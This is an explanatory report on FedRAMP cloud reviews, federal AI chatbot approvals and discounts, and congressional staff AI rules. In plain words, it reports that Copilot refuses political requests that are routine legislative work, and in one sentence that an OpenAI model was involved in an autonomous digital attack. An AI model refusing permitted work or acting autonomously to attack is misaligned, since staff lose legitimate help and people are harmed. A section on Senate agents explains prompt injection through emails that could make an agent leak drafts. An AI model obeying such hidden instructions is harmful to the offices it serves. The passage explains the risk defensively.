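In summer 2023, Chinese state hackers stole emails from senior US officials through GCC, the cheaper version of the product, which FedRAMP had also authorized. That October, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High, which meant Microsoft would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but they still had no complete diagrams.

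Microsoft and the Justice Department fought the decision together, and at a meeting in December 2023 the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, criticised FedRAMP's work. Pete Waterman, who became FedRAMP's director in 2024, restarted the review with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how promptly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product on December 26, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

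Microsoft replied that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, its main contact with the reviewers, conceded that there was "always something missing" from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for drawing them. The company said it had never received the 2024 team's findings and had since met the conditions of its approval. Rogers took a job at Microsoft in 2025. The company said her hiring had nothing to do with her decisions on GCC High. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the product but said FedRAMP had since made "significant reforms" to its governance.

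Bergin's complaint has some merit, because reviewers who want a particular diagram should say exactly what it must contain. However, FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and the second team dropped the diagrams and still reached the same conclusion. The 2023 break-in is weaker evidence against GCC High than it may seem, since the hackers got into a different version of the product. The reviewers argued that they could not tell whether GCC High was safe, which is a weaker claim than saying it was unsafe.

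### Why a product in wide use is hard to refuse

The 2024 team's summary gave the reason for approval plainly: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H."

This happened because the sponsor's decision came before the central review, and agencies could deploy the product while that review dragged on. The Marketplace listed GCC High as "in process", which advertised it to other buyers, and agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Defence contractors also bought it, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. With each new customer, a refusal would have forced more organisations to move their email and files to another service or risk breaching their contracts.

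The sponsor was also no longer independent. If FedRAMP had refused the product, Rogers would have been responsible for a system the government's own experts had rejected. Her department also had a reasonable argument for keeping it. The department considered the product an improvement on the old government-run data centres, and refusing a cloud service doesn't remove the risk if the data goes back to a worse system.

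Kaspersky was easier to ban than GCC High because few agencies had it, and those that did could switch to another antivirus program. FedRAMP could have kept GCC High from becoming harder to refuse by forbidding new deployments during the review, but because the review took nearly five years, that would have amounted to a refusal.

### How FedRAMP 20x works

GSA announced a new process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. FedRAMP initially approved 12 of 26 submissions in the first pilot, for Low-impact services, and eight of 14 in the second, for Moderate services, with more approvals to follow in both. The final rules came out in June 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications under Rev5.

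A company starts by choosing one of four classes, which replace the three impact levels. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Class B corresponds to Low, C to Moderate and D to High. Class A is a new entry level for companies that plan to move up later. According to Schellman, an assessment firm, it lets them reuse audits they already have for commercial customers. FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate.

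The company then has to show that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators. Under Rev5 it might have written a paragraph explaining that administrators need a second proof of identity to log in, but under 20x it is supposed to supply data from its systems showing whether this is true. It provides this evidence in a form that software can read and keeps it up to date.

A company no longer needs a sponsor to apply for the first three classes, so it can be certified before it has any federal customers. Class D is still at the pilot stage. Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP's Move to Certification Classes* (2026), written before the final rules, predicted that Class D would keep the sponsor requirement. An agency must still make its own decision to operate a certified service.

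After certification, the company has to keep checking its machines and fixing flaws. How fast it should fix a flaw depends on how much the flaw could harm agencies, whether attackers could probably exploit it, and whether they can reach it from the internet. The table gives the deadlines in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) for the most harmful flaws that attackers could probably exploit.

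| Class | Old level | Flaw reachable from the internet | Flaw not reachable from the internet | Checks on machines under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 4 days | 8 days | Monthly (recommended) |
| B | Low | 4 days | 8 days | Every 7 days |
| C | Moderate | 2 days | 4 days | Every 3 days |
| D | High | 12 hours | 1 day | Not yet set |

The deadlines run from when the company has evaluated the flaw, and a partial fix meets the deadline if it reduces the possible harm. The same deadlines apply to services certified under Rev5, but those in Classes C and D need to check their machines only once a month.

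The rules on flaws become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. Under them, companies "must" find and track flaws and, in Classes B and C, carry out the regular checks, but they "should" meet the deadlines. A company that takes a week to fix a flaw with a two-day deadline has therefore missed a recommendation. Waterman has taken a harder line in public, saying that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

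FedRAMP built all this while its budget and staff shrank. Its budget for 2025 fell from $22 million to $11 million and it lost 50 staff, according to GovWhitePapers. ProPublica put the later budget at $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and the remaining staff at about two dozen. By May 2026 the programme was hiring security engineers again, according to FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

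By early November 2026, seven services had full Class A certifications and one, from an AI search company, had a full Class C certification (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). About two dozen more held pilot certifications, and nearly 100 products had begun the process.

### Does 20x raise or lower the bar?

The best argument for 20x is that a written plan goes out of date as soon as the system changes. Waterman and his chief of staff argue in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust* that the government should replace occasional assessments with constant evidence of how a service is running. Checking every three days will catch a misconfigured server sooner than checking every month. The deadlines for fixes are also much shorter. In 2025, FedRAMP proposed a three-day limit for serious flaws, which Synack's *FedRAMP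 forges ahead with faster vulnerability remediation* noted was ten times faster than the existing guideline.

FedRAMP's old paperwork review was lengthy, but passing it didn't guarantee that a cloud company would see urgent security messages. In 2025, the government's cybersecurity agency issued an emergency directive about compromised Cisco devices. FedRAMP found that its messages about the directive "systematically failed" to reach approved companies because nobody was monitoring their inboxes. FedRAMP now tests the inboxes, and a company that doesn't respond can lose its certification.

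Dropping the sponsor requirement could help too. In the GCC High case, the sponsor was already using the product when it pressed FedRAMP to approve it. If certification comes before the first sale, FedRAMP can refuse a service without disrupting any agency. A larger Marketplace should also give agencies fewer reasons to use unapproved services.

Critics reply that FedRAMP judges less under the new process. People who have worked for the programme told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. Companies now largely "define and justify their own security methods", according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, and a small staff under pressure to approve services at a record pace has limited time to challenge them. When a service has no sponsor, FedRAMP may certify it before any agency has examined it. Assessors still have a conflict of interest wherever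 the company chooses and pays them. FedRAMP planned to assess three AI products itself, which avoids that conflict but means the office reviews its own assessments.

The two sides also disagree about what FedRAMP is for. OMB's 2024 memorandum required the programme to be capable of "rigorous reviews" and to validate companies' security claims. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

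That works only if agencies can use the information, and many probably can't. In December 2025 Waterman told FedRAMP's board that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, because FedRAMP had not given them a clear starting point, according to a letter FedRAMP (2025) published. Fed Gov Today's *Insights from Conversations at the Carahsoft Summit on FedRAMP* reports that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned that agencies might lack the staff or expertise to act on a certification.

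For routine faults, such as an unpatched server or a badly configured account, 20x looks like an improvement, provided companies treat the deadlines as binding. It is less clear that 20x would have handled GCC High better. Automated checks can show that a known connection is encrypted, but reviewers of GCC High were worried about connections that Microsoft had not mapped for them. Finding those requires an expert with the time to keep asking questions and the authority to refuse approval.

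Other governments' programmes don't settle whether FedRAMP has made cloud services safer. GovRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US state and local governments, draws on the same catalogue of controls as FedRAMP, according to Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, and Texas accepts GovRAMP's "Ready" status towards its own scheme. Because the controls overlap so heavily, comparing these programmes with FedRAMP would reveal little about whether the controls prevent breaches. Australia is a more useful contrast because it closed its central list of certified cloud services in 2020 and left each agency to judge a service from an assessor's report. GSA now describes a similar role for American agencies, and both approaches depend heavily on agencies having staff who can read the report critically.

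## How did AI companies get their products approved for federal use?

AI companies first sold to federal agencies through cloud services that FedRAMP had already approved. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had no approval of their own, so they typically had to work with established suppliers, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to agencies through its Azure cloud in June 2023, and the version in its separate government cloud gained FedRAMP approval at the High level in August 2024. Anthropic offered its models through Amazon and Google.

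This route was quick because a cloud company can add a model to the services its existing approval covers. Google also did this with its own chatbot for agencies, Gemini for Government, which Google's *FedRAMP overview* lists as part of the High package for Google Cloud.

The arrangement favoured the big cloud companies, which already had contracts with agencies. Microsoft and Google were also promoting their own AI tools to those agencies, so a lab without its own approval depended on companies that could also be its competitors. Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) describes direct hosting as a way for AI companies to avoid complications in their partnerships with established government contractors.

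### Separate government editions

The labs also made versions of their products for government. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Agencies installed it in their own space on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which gave them more control over security but left them responsible for meeting the government's rules. It had most of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies. Its main model was GPT-4o, which the public had been using since May 2024, while paying ChatGPT customers already had o1, a newer model for harder reasoning problems.

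Anthropic changed the model itself for national security agencies that handle classified information, announcing Claude Gov in June 2025. Anthropic said these models refused less often when given classified material and were better at reading intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Civilian agencies got a different product, Claude for Government.

By 2026 the gap between government and commercial models had narrowed, at least at OpenAI. That April, OpenAI (2026) announced its FedRAMP Moderate approval and said agencies could use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models were available in the government version by August 4.

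The remaining gap was mostly in features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says the government version of ChatGPT supports only chat mode, so an agency could have a recent model but lack some of the tools that let commercial customers give it longer tasks. OpenAI says it is narrowing this gap by notifying FedRAMP of significant changes as it adds features.

Google argued against separate government clouds and said its Workspace office software served agencies and ordinary customers from the same infrastructure. In principle, this means agencies don't have to wait for a special edition to catch up. But agencies that need the High level for Google's government chatbot must put everything in a specially configured part of Google's cloud, according to the company's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*.

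A FedRAMP approval covers the security of the service, not how the model behaves. Kelley noted that GPT-5.6 reached agencies only weeks after one of OpenAI's advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

### The AI priority track

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the heads of technology at federal agencies, asked FedRAMP to move AI chatbots to the front of the queue. FedRAMP posted its criteria six days later. The track was only for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) required each service to:

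- offer the controls large organisations expect, such as single sign-on, access based on a person's role, and usage analytics;
- keep customers' data separate, and keep any model information derived from training on that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise;
- show demand from at least five of the largest agencies, or have a recommendation from the Council;
- be on sale through GSA's main purchasing schedule;
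- be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x within two months of acceptance.

The third and fourth criteria favoured companies that agencies already knew. GSA had added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the purchasing schedule only that month, which saved agencies months of negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). A start-up with a good chatbot but no federal customers would have needed the Council's recommendation. GSA also warned that the "intense focus" on this track would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

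FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on the priority list on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete approval at the Low level by early November. Then the government shut down from October 1 to November 12. In December FedRAMP set a new target of January 2026 for three unnamed services, evidently ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity.

FedRAMP roughly met the revised target. Its current listing for ChatGPT gives a certification date of January 9, 2026, presumably for the Low approval. Its other listings give January 21 for *Gemini for Government* and February 1 for *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. But on February 19, Fast Company quoted an unnamed person saying that all three were still on the verge of approval. The official dates are probably more reliable, but the companies may not have been told immediately.

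OpenAI's approval took just over four months from the day it joined the list. Excluding the six weeks of the shutdown, it took nearly three months, which still missed the two-month standard. That was much faster than most FedRAMP approvals in 2024, but the comparison overstates the new track's speed because a Low approval has fewer requirements than a Moderate one.

A Low approval also limited the information agencies could use with a product. Google tells agencies that Gemini's Low approval covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. An employee could use it to shorten a published report, but not to summarise a confidential personnel file. Google's customers could use the High version for more sensitive work. OpenAI had no higher FedRAMP approval for the service it hosted itself until April 27, 2026, when it announced Moderate approval for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API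 that developers use to build on its models.

### Where the companies stand

Perplexity was the first company to reach Class C (Moderate) under FedRAMP's final 2026 rules. The listing's status date was October 28, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026), and FedRAMP announced the certification on November 2. Will reported that the certification let GSA and the Department of Agriculture use the service. OpenAI also has Class C status, but received it through the pilot.

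Google has a High approval through Google Cloud and a pilot certification at Class B (Low). Anthropic had started but not finished the 20x process by early November. Agencies could already use its models through other companies' approved clouds, so the delay mainly affected how Anthropic could sell them.

Microsoft was not among the first three companies on the priority track, and it needed the track less because it already ran approved government clouds. FedScoop reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made Grok for Government available to agencies in summer 2025, but Will's November 2026 account of the 20x programme did not mention the company. xAI may have relied on another company's approval or on decisions by individual agencies.

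It is hard to tell how much agencies use these approvals. The ChatGPT listing shows one agency authorization and the Gemini listing shows two. FedRAMP said in November 2026 that agencies were already using the pilot-certified products widely, but it admitted that it lacked the data to show this in its Marketplace. Both the authorization counts and FedRAMP's statement are therefore weak evidence of how much agencies use the products.

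### Chatbots for a dollar or less

While FedRAMP was still reviewing the chatbots, their makers offered them to agencies almost free. The offers were part of OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates directly with technology companies for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced the OpenAI deal on August 6, 2025, five months before ChatGPT's first FedRAMP date. The deal gave agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, according to MeriTalk.

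Rivals followed within weeks. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. GSA (2025) described xAI's price of 42 cents as the lowest to date, but FedScoop reported that Perplexity later offered 18 months for 25 cents.

| Company | Opening price | Announced | End of the opening offer | Terms after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | August 6, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | No licence fee and 50% off usage until December 31, 2028 |
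| Anthropic | $1 | August 12, 2025 | October 31, 2026, after one extension | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | August 21, 2025 | February 28, 2027, after two extensions | Not announced |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | September 25, 2025 | March 2027 | Not announced |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | November 19, 2025 | About May 2027 | Not announced |

Reports of Anthropic's price differ. FedScoop reported $1 per agency in August 2025, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported $1 per user. Either price was far below a normal commercial one.

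Several people told FedScoop that the low prices looked like an attempt to make agencies speed up their internal approvals. FedRAMP also seems to have expected agencies to adopt the tools quickly. In December 2025 it said its first AI approvals would help by "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". Agencies had similarly adopted Microsoft's GCC High before FedRAMP finished reviewing it.

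GSA both negotiated the prices and ran FedRAMP, which also acted as the assessor for the first three products. A refusal would have embarrassed GSA, which had just announced the deals, but this doesn't show that FedRAMP approved an insecure chatbot.

### What happened at renewal

OpenAI's opening offer ended on September 30, 2026. Its new agreement runs for 27 months and charges agencies for what they use. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says the company dropped its standard fee of $15 per user per month and halved its usage charges. The fee alone would have cost an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which raised the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million.

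Anthropic also switched to usage charges. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on October 27 that agencies would get 40 percent off with no minimum purchase. Google kept its old price, extending its 47-cent offer for a second time, until the end of February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

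The new terms make it easy to stop using a service, but they make budgeting harder. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A short question costs little, while an AI agent that works through thousands of documents can cost a lot. The research firm Gartner warned that customers can't easily predict these costs because vendors don't clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

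Even with the 50 percent discount, OpenAI's product may not be cheaper for an agency than another product, depending on OpenAI's ordinary price. An agency's total bill also depends on how much its staff use the product, but there is no minimum order.

### Do the discounts lock agencies in?

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that low opening prices make a purchase look safe while hiding the cost of leaving later. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that she expects agencies to be tied to a product by their staff's attachment to it rather than by technical barriers. Staff save their projects in a chatbot and build their routines around it, so an agency that switches has to undo months of work. This weakens the agency's position when the vendor names a new price. She advised agencies to secure good terms while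 vendors were still competing for their business, and to build up the ability to leave.

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compared the AI deals with an earlier offer from Microsoft. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help strengthen the government's defences. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade.

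ProPublica reported in November 2024 that agencies that installed the upgrade had to pay for it when the free period ended, because replacing it would have been costly and disruptive. Former employees said Microsoft had expected this. Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. The upgrade moved customers to an expensive subscription called G5. In September 2025, Microsoft offered agencies that already had G5 up to a year of its AI assistant, Copilot, at no extra cost.

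Copilot fits the precedent well because it works inside the Microsoft software where agencies already keep their email and documents. An independent chatbot is easier to replace, since staff can ask Gemini the same question they asked ChatGPT, although they may lose their saved projects and any tools the agency has built around ChatGPT.

The government argues that agencies need to try AI before they can buy it sensibly. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said in GSA's announcement of the new OpenAI deal that agencies had wanted to test new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. She has also argued that when agencies buy separately, the government loses bargaining power and gets inconsistent terms. Her predecessor, Josh Gruenbaum, said in GSA's (2025) announcement of the Google deal that the deal gave agencies "vital flexibility".

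These are good arguments for a trial and for buying as a group, but less convincing ones for a price of 47 cents, since a vendor that charges almost nothing expects to make its money later. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, seems to have understood this. In December 2025 he said he didn't expect renewals to cost $1, but hoped vendors would use the trial year to show what each agency had used and what it had cost to provide.

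GSA said in September 2026 that OneGov's AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and widened access for some 3.5 million federal employees. It did not say which prices it had compared the discounts with. If it used list prices, the savings include discounts on subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price. The employee figure measures access rather than use. OpenAI reported more than one million government users, including state and local staff.

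The renewals so far don't support the most pessimistic version of the lock-in argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept large discounts and asked for no minimum purchase, even though agencies had used their products for a year. Competition probably helped, since Google was still charging 47 cents. But there have been only two renewals, and no public figures show how many agencies switched products or tried to. A stronger test of lock-in will come when the discounts end and a vendor no longer needs to win customers from its rivals.

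### Who gained?

The new approval process widened the choice of tools for routine work. OpenAI gained a route to civilian agencies that did not depend on Microsoft. Perplexity gained even more for its size, because it got a FedRAMP certification before most larger rivals and without the backing of a government cloud business. A dozen other services, some from small companies, also won pilot certifications at Class C.

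Agencies have fewer options for sensitive work. FedRAMP had issued no 20x certifications at Class D (High) by early November 2026, so agencies that need that level still have to rely mainly on the established clouds. OpenAI directs customers with sensitive workloads to ChatGPT Gov or Amazon's government cloud.

The OneGov prices worked against the wider choice that approval created. OpenAI and Google can afford to give a chatbot away for a year or more, but a smaller company usually can't. Even if it gets a FedRAMP certification, which no longer requires an agency sponsor, its potential customers may already have a chatbot they got for less than a dollar.

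## How have legislatures restricted AI tools for their own staff?

The US House of Representatives set its first rule on AI chatbots for staff in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, Chief Administrative Officer Szpindor (2023) told staff that the only AI chatbot they could use was ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version of ChatGPT.

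She attached three conditions. Staff could experiment with ChatGPT Plus but not make it part of their regular work. They could not paste in text that was not already public. They also had to turn on privacy settings, which were off by default, so that OpenAI would not keep their chat history or train its models on it.

The House first persuaded OpenAI to change its legal terms. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Szpindor's deputy, Clocker (2024), told the Committee on House Administration that House lawyers and security staff had also reviewed Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot), but that neither met the House's requirements. He did not say which of OpenAI's terms had changed.

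Some members thought the rule was too strict. FedScoop reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, argued that staff should be free to use AI tools for any purpose they chose.

From April 2023, the House gave free ChatGPT Plus licences to offices that agreed to report how they used it. More than 200 staff from about 150 offices took part. According to Clocker, they used it to proofread, summarise reports and draft press releases, but found it unreliable on legislative text and court cases. One participant said it had cut the response time on all of the office's letters to constituents, which sounds like the regular use the memo had forbidden. The Committee on House Administration (2023) reported that by December 2023 officials were discussing whether to relax the limit on regular use.

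### Why the House blocked Copilot and then bought it

The House blocked Copilot in March 2024 because of concern about where it might send House data. Paid versions worked inside Word, Excel and Outlook, so a leak could have exposed more than the text somebody chose to paste into a chatbot. The House did not object to the underlying model. Copilot ran on OpenAI's technology, as Axios noted, and the House still allowed ChatGPT Plus. The Committee on House Administration approved ChatGPT Plus for some of its own staff in March and April 2024.

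The House reversed its position eighteen months later. On September 17, 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that 6,000 staff would get Copilot in a one-year pilot, according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall*. The rollout was slower than he had promised. Offices could not sign up until January 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

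The 2024 block covered the commercial version of Copilot, whereas the 2025 agreement brought in Copilot with Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and OneDrive storage. Officials believed this was more secure because it kept congressional work inside a single system. Neither FedScoop nor The Washington Post reported whether this was the government edition Microsoft had promised in 2024.

The House had adopted a general AI policy in August 2024, and its officials had spent more than two years testing and reviewing AI tools. They also worried about falling behind the executive branch, which was adopting AI quickly. One person familiar with House operations told The Washington Post that if Congress did not keep pace, "then we're not performing effective oversight."

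The new version probably made approval possible because it addressed the objection about data. It doesn't fully explain the timing, though, since Microsoft had planned to deliver its government tools in 2024. The House's review process may account for much of the delay. Wilson told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that approvals often took more than a year and that some applicants never got a formal answer (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

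Aubrey Wilson used to work for the committee that approves the House's tools and is now at the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff. She argued that the delays "do not make the House more secure", but offered no evidence on security. The Copilot case suggests otherwise, since by waiting the House got a version that its officials considered safer. Her criticism of the process is more convincing, since every product goes through the same review regardless of risk. She proposed a faster path for low-risk requests, such as minor updates to products the House already uses. That path would need care, because an update can add AI to an approved product. Clocker had warned in 2024 that the House would have to re-examine its roughly 160 approved cloud services if they added AI features.

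By August 2026, House staff were using only about half of the 6,000 Copilot licences, though officials had extended the deal. One possible reason is that Copilot refuses political requests, including requests to criticise a party or politician. This restriction makes sense in most government offices but is awkward in a legislature, where criticising the other party is routine work.

### Rules that few staff know

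House guidance now lets staff use approved chatbots for much of their ordinary work, including help with drafting bills. Staff may not enter sensitive material such as constituents' personal information, make deepfakes, or use AI for personnel decisions or to finalise legislation.

In summer 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The summary included the words "Claude responded" and a time stamp because a staff member had pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it closely. The Washington Post found that using AI for the summary had not broken House rules.

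In theory, staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, be fired or even go to prison. But nobody the newspaper asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone for it. Most of the staff it interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and a former senior Republican aide called his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude "a free-for-all". The newspaper interviewed a little over two dozen members and staff, too few to show how common violations are. Still, the House relies mainly on staff to report themselves or each other, and people who don't know the rules can't do that reliably.

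Individual members therefore have more influence over daily use than the chamber does. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to improve their work but not to write finished speeches. She requires training, and her office runs unannounced checks. Other members have banned AI from their offices completely, according to Wilson, whom Tews interviewed for *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026).

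### The Senate's approvals

The Senate at first allowed more products than the House. In 2023 it permitted ChatGPT, Bard and Bing's chatbot, but only for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In October 2025 it adopted a two-tier policy that limits Tier 1 tools to non-sensitive data and allows Tier 2 tools to handle official Senate data.

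The first Tier 2 approvals, in March 2026, covered Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The approval memo, printed in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, made Copilot available to all staff immediately. Each employee could also get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, with details to follow within 30 days.

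Senate staff got Microsoft's Copilot before Google's and OpenAI's tools because Copilot Chat was already part of the Senate's Microsoft 365 contract and cost nothing extra, according to the Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's security and much of its technology. In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, Hemingway (2026) also asked for $2.8 million to pay for AI licences after the 2026 budget year. Google and OpenAI had to wait for the Senate to assign licences, whereas Microsoft could reach every Senate employee through software they used each day.

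By June 2026 the House had approved Claude but the Senate had not, according to Tews. The public can't easily find out why, because neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the standards for approval. Wilson told FedScoop that this makes it hard to hold the chambers accountable or compare them with executive agencies. The Senate had more than 40 further AI reviews under way in April 2026.

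### Tools that can search files and email

The March memo stressed that Copilot Chat has access only to what a user puts into a prompt and does not search Senate drives, shared folders, email or Teams chats on its own. That description did not ban tools that can search those sources, but the Senate's approval system has a similar effect in practice, because staff cannot use a tool with official data until it has Tier 2 approval.

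Senators were debating how to govern AI when Hemingway testified in April 2026, but the Senate had not approved any AI agents for their official work. Agents can carry out a series of actions for a user, and Hemingway gave booking plane tickets as an example. She said her office would review them in the budget year starting that October.

Security is a good reason for this caution. Congressional offices receive email from anyone, and a language model can follow instructions hidden in an email as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. If a staff member pastes a malicious letter into a chatbot that has no other access, the attack can expose little. But an agent that can read the inbox, search the drives and send messages could find an unpublished bill and email it to the attacker.

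An agent can also make an ordinary access mistake worse. If somebody has accidentally shared a confidential folder with the whole office, most staff may never notice, but an agent searching every available file will find it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the international organisation of national parliaments. Its *Implementing AI in parliaments* describes an event where parliaments that discussed the subject also considered agents harder to govern than chatbots.

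The restriction applies only to systems the Senate controls. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he had exported his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account and used it to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, which now updates itself after each conversation. The article does not say which chamber he works for, but neither chamber's restrictions on office systems would prevent this on a personal account.

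Hemingway also planned to test AI models that run on the Senate's own computers rather than in the cloud. This would keep data away from outside suppliers, but it would not prevent prompt injection. An agent running there could still act on instructions in a malicious email if it had permission to send messages.

### What House spending records show

Offices in the U.S. House of Representatives can also buy approved tools from their own budgets, and some of those purchases are public. CNBC searched the House's *Statement of Disbursements*, a quarterly spending report, for payments to AI companies. Quartz (2026) reported that 88 percent of the money CNBC could identify in the year to March 31, 2026 went to ChatGPT.

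That percentage covers only ChatGPT and Claude, whose payments add up to CNBC's whole total. POPVOX, a civic technology company, included more products and a slightly longer period in its own count and found a lower share for ChatGPT.

| | CNBC's count | POPVOX's count |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| Products in the total | ChatGPT and Claude | ChatGPT, Claude, Otter.ai, Descript, Grok and a few others |
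| Total | $113,740 | $156,693 |
| ChatGPT | $100,580 (88%) | $112,442 (72%) |
| Claude | $13,160 (12%) | $13,396 (9%) |

In CNBC's count, Democratic members' offices spent $54,165 and Republican members' offices $15,782. The remaining $43,793 presumably came from committees and central House offices. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports ChatGPT purchases in 44 Democratic and 27 Republican offices, or about one in six members' offices. Republican offices may rely more on Copilot or free accounts, so the party gap doesn't show that Democrats use AI more.

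The headline of that article overstates what the records show. They cover only the House, and they leave out free accounts and AI bundled into larger software contracts. POPVOX found no payment labelled Copilot, although the House had bought 6,000 licences. It found that the Chief Administrative Officer had paid Microsoft nearly $2.2 million, but the descriptions were too general to show how much was for AI. A search for "Gemini" found only a $63.75 food and drink purchase. None of the main AI vendors appeared in the Senate records it searched.

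The 88 percent figure could be a misleading measure of use. At $20 a month, $100,580 would pay for about 420 ChatGPT subscriptions for a year, while the House had roughly 3,000 Copilot licences in use by August 2026. Some offices may have bought more expensive ChatGPT plans or shared accounts, and the number of licences in use is weak evidence of how often people used Copilot. Even so, more House staff may well have been using Copilot than paid versions of ChatGPT.

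### Did early approval help ChatGPT?

Early approval probably helped ChatGPT get ahead of Claude. ChatGPT Plus was the only chatbot the House allowed from June 2023 until at least January 2024. The House gave its first 40 licences to aides from both parties, and OpenAI later helped run training for senior congressional staff, according to Quartz. Staff who learned to use ChatGPT during that period had a reason to keep paying for it after the House approved other tools.

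But ChatGPT was also the best-known chatbot outside Congress, so it might have led anyway. Spending also grew long after ChatGPT had become popular. POPVOX found that House offices spent 3.5 times as much on AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier. Copilot's refusal to write political material could also have led some offices to pay for a second chatbot.

The Senate allowed three companies' chatbots in 2023, so if ChatGPT took a similar share there, the House's early approval would look less important. However, the Senate's records don't identify AI vendors clearly enough to check. It could also help to test whether House offices that received free licences in 2023 now spend more on ChatGPT than similar offices that didn't.

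The amounts are tiny for the companies. OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, about ten times what CNBC found House offices had paid for ChatGPT in a year. The people who use these tools will help write AI laws, so their familiarity with a product may be worth more to its maker than their subscriptions. Eric Petry of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told CNBC that members and staff should try a range of AI products before they regulate the industry.

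### Legislatures that chose differently

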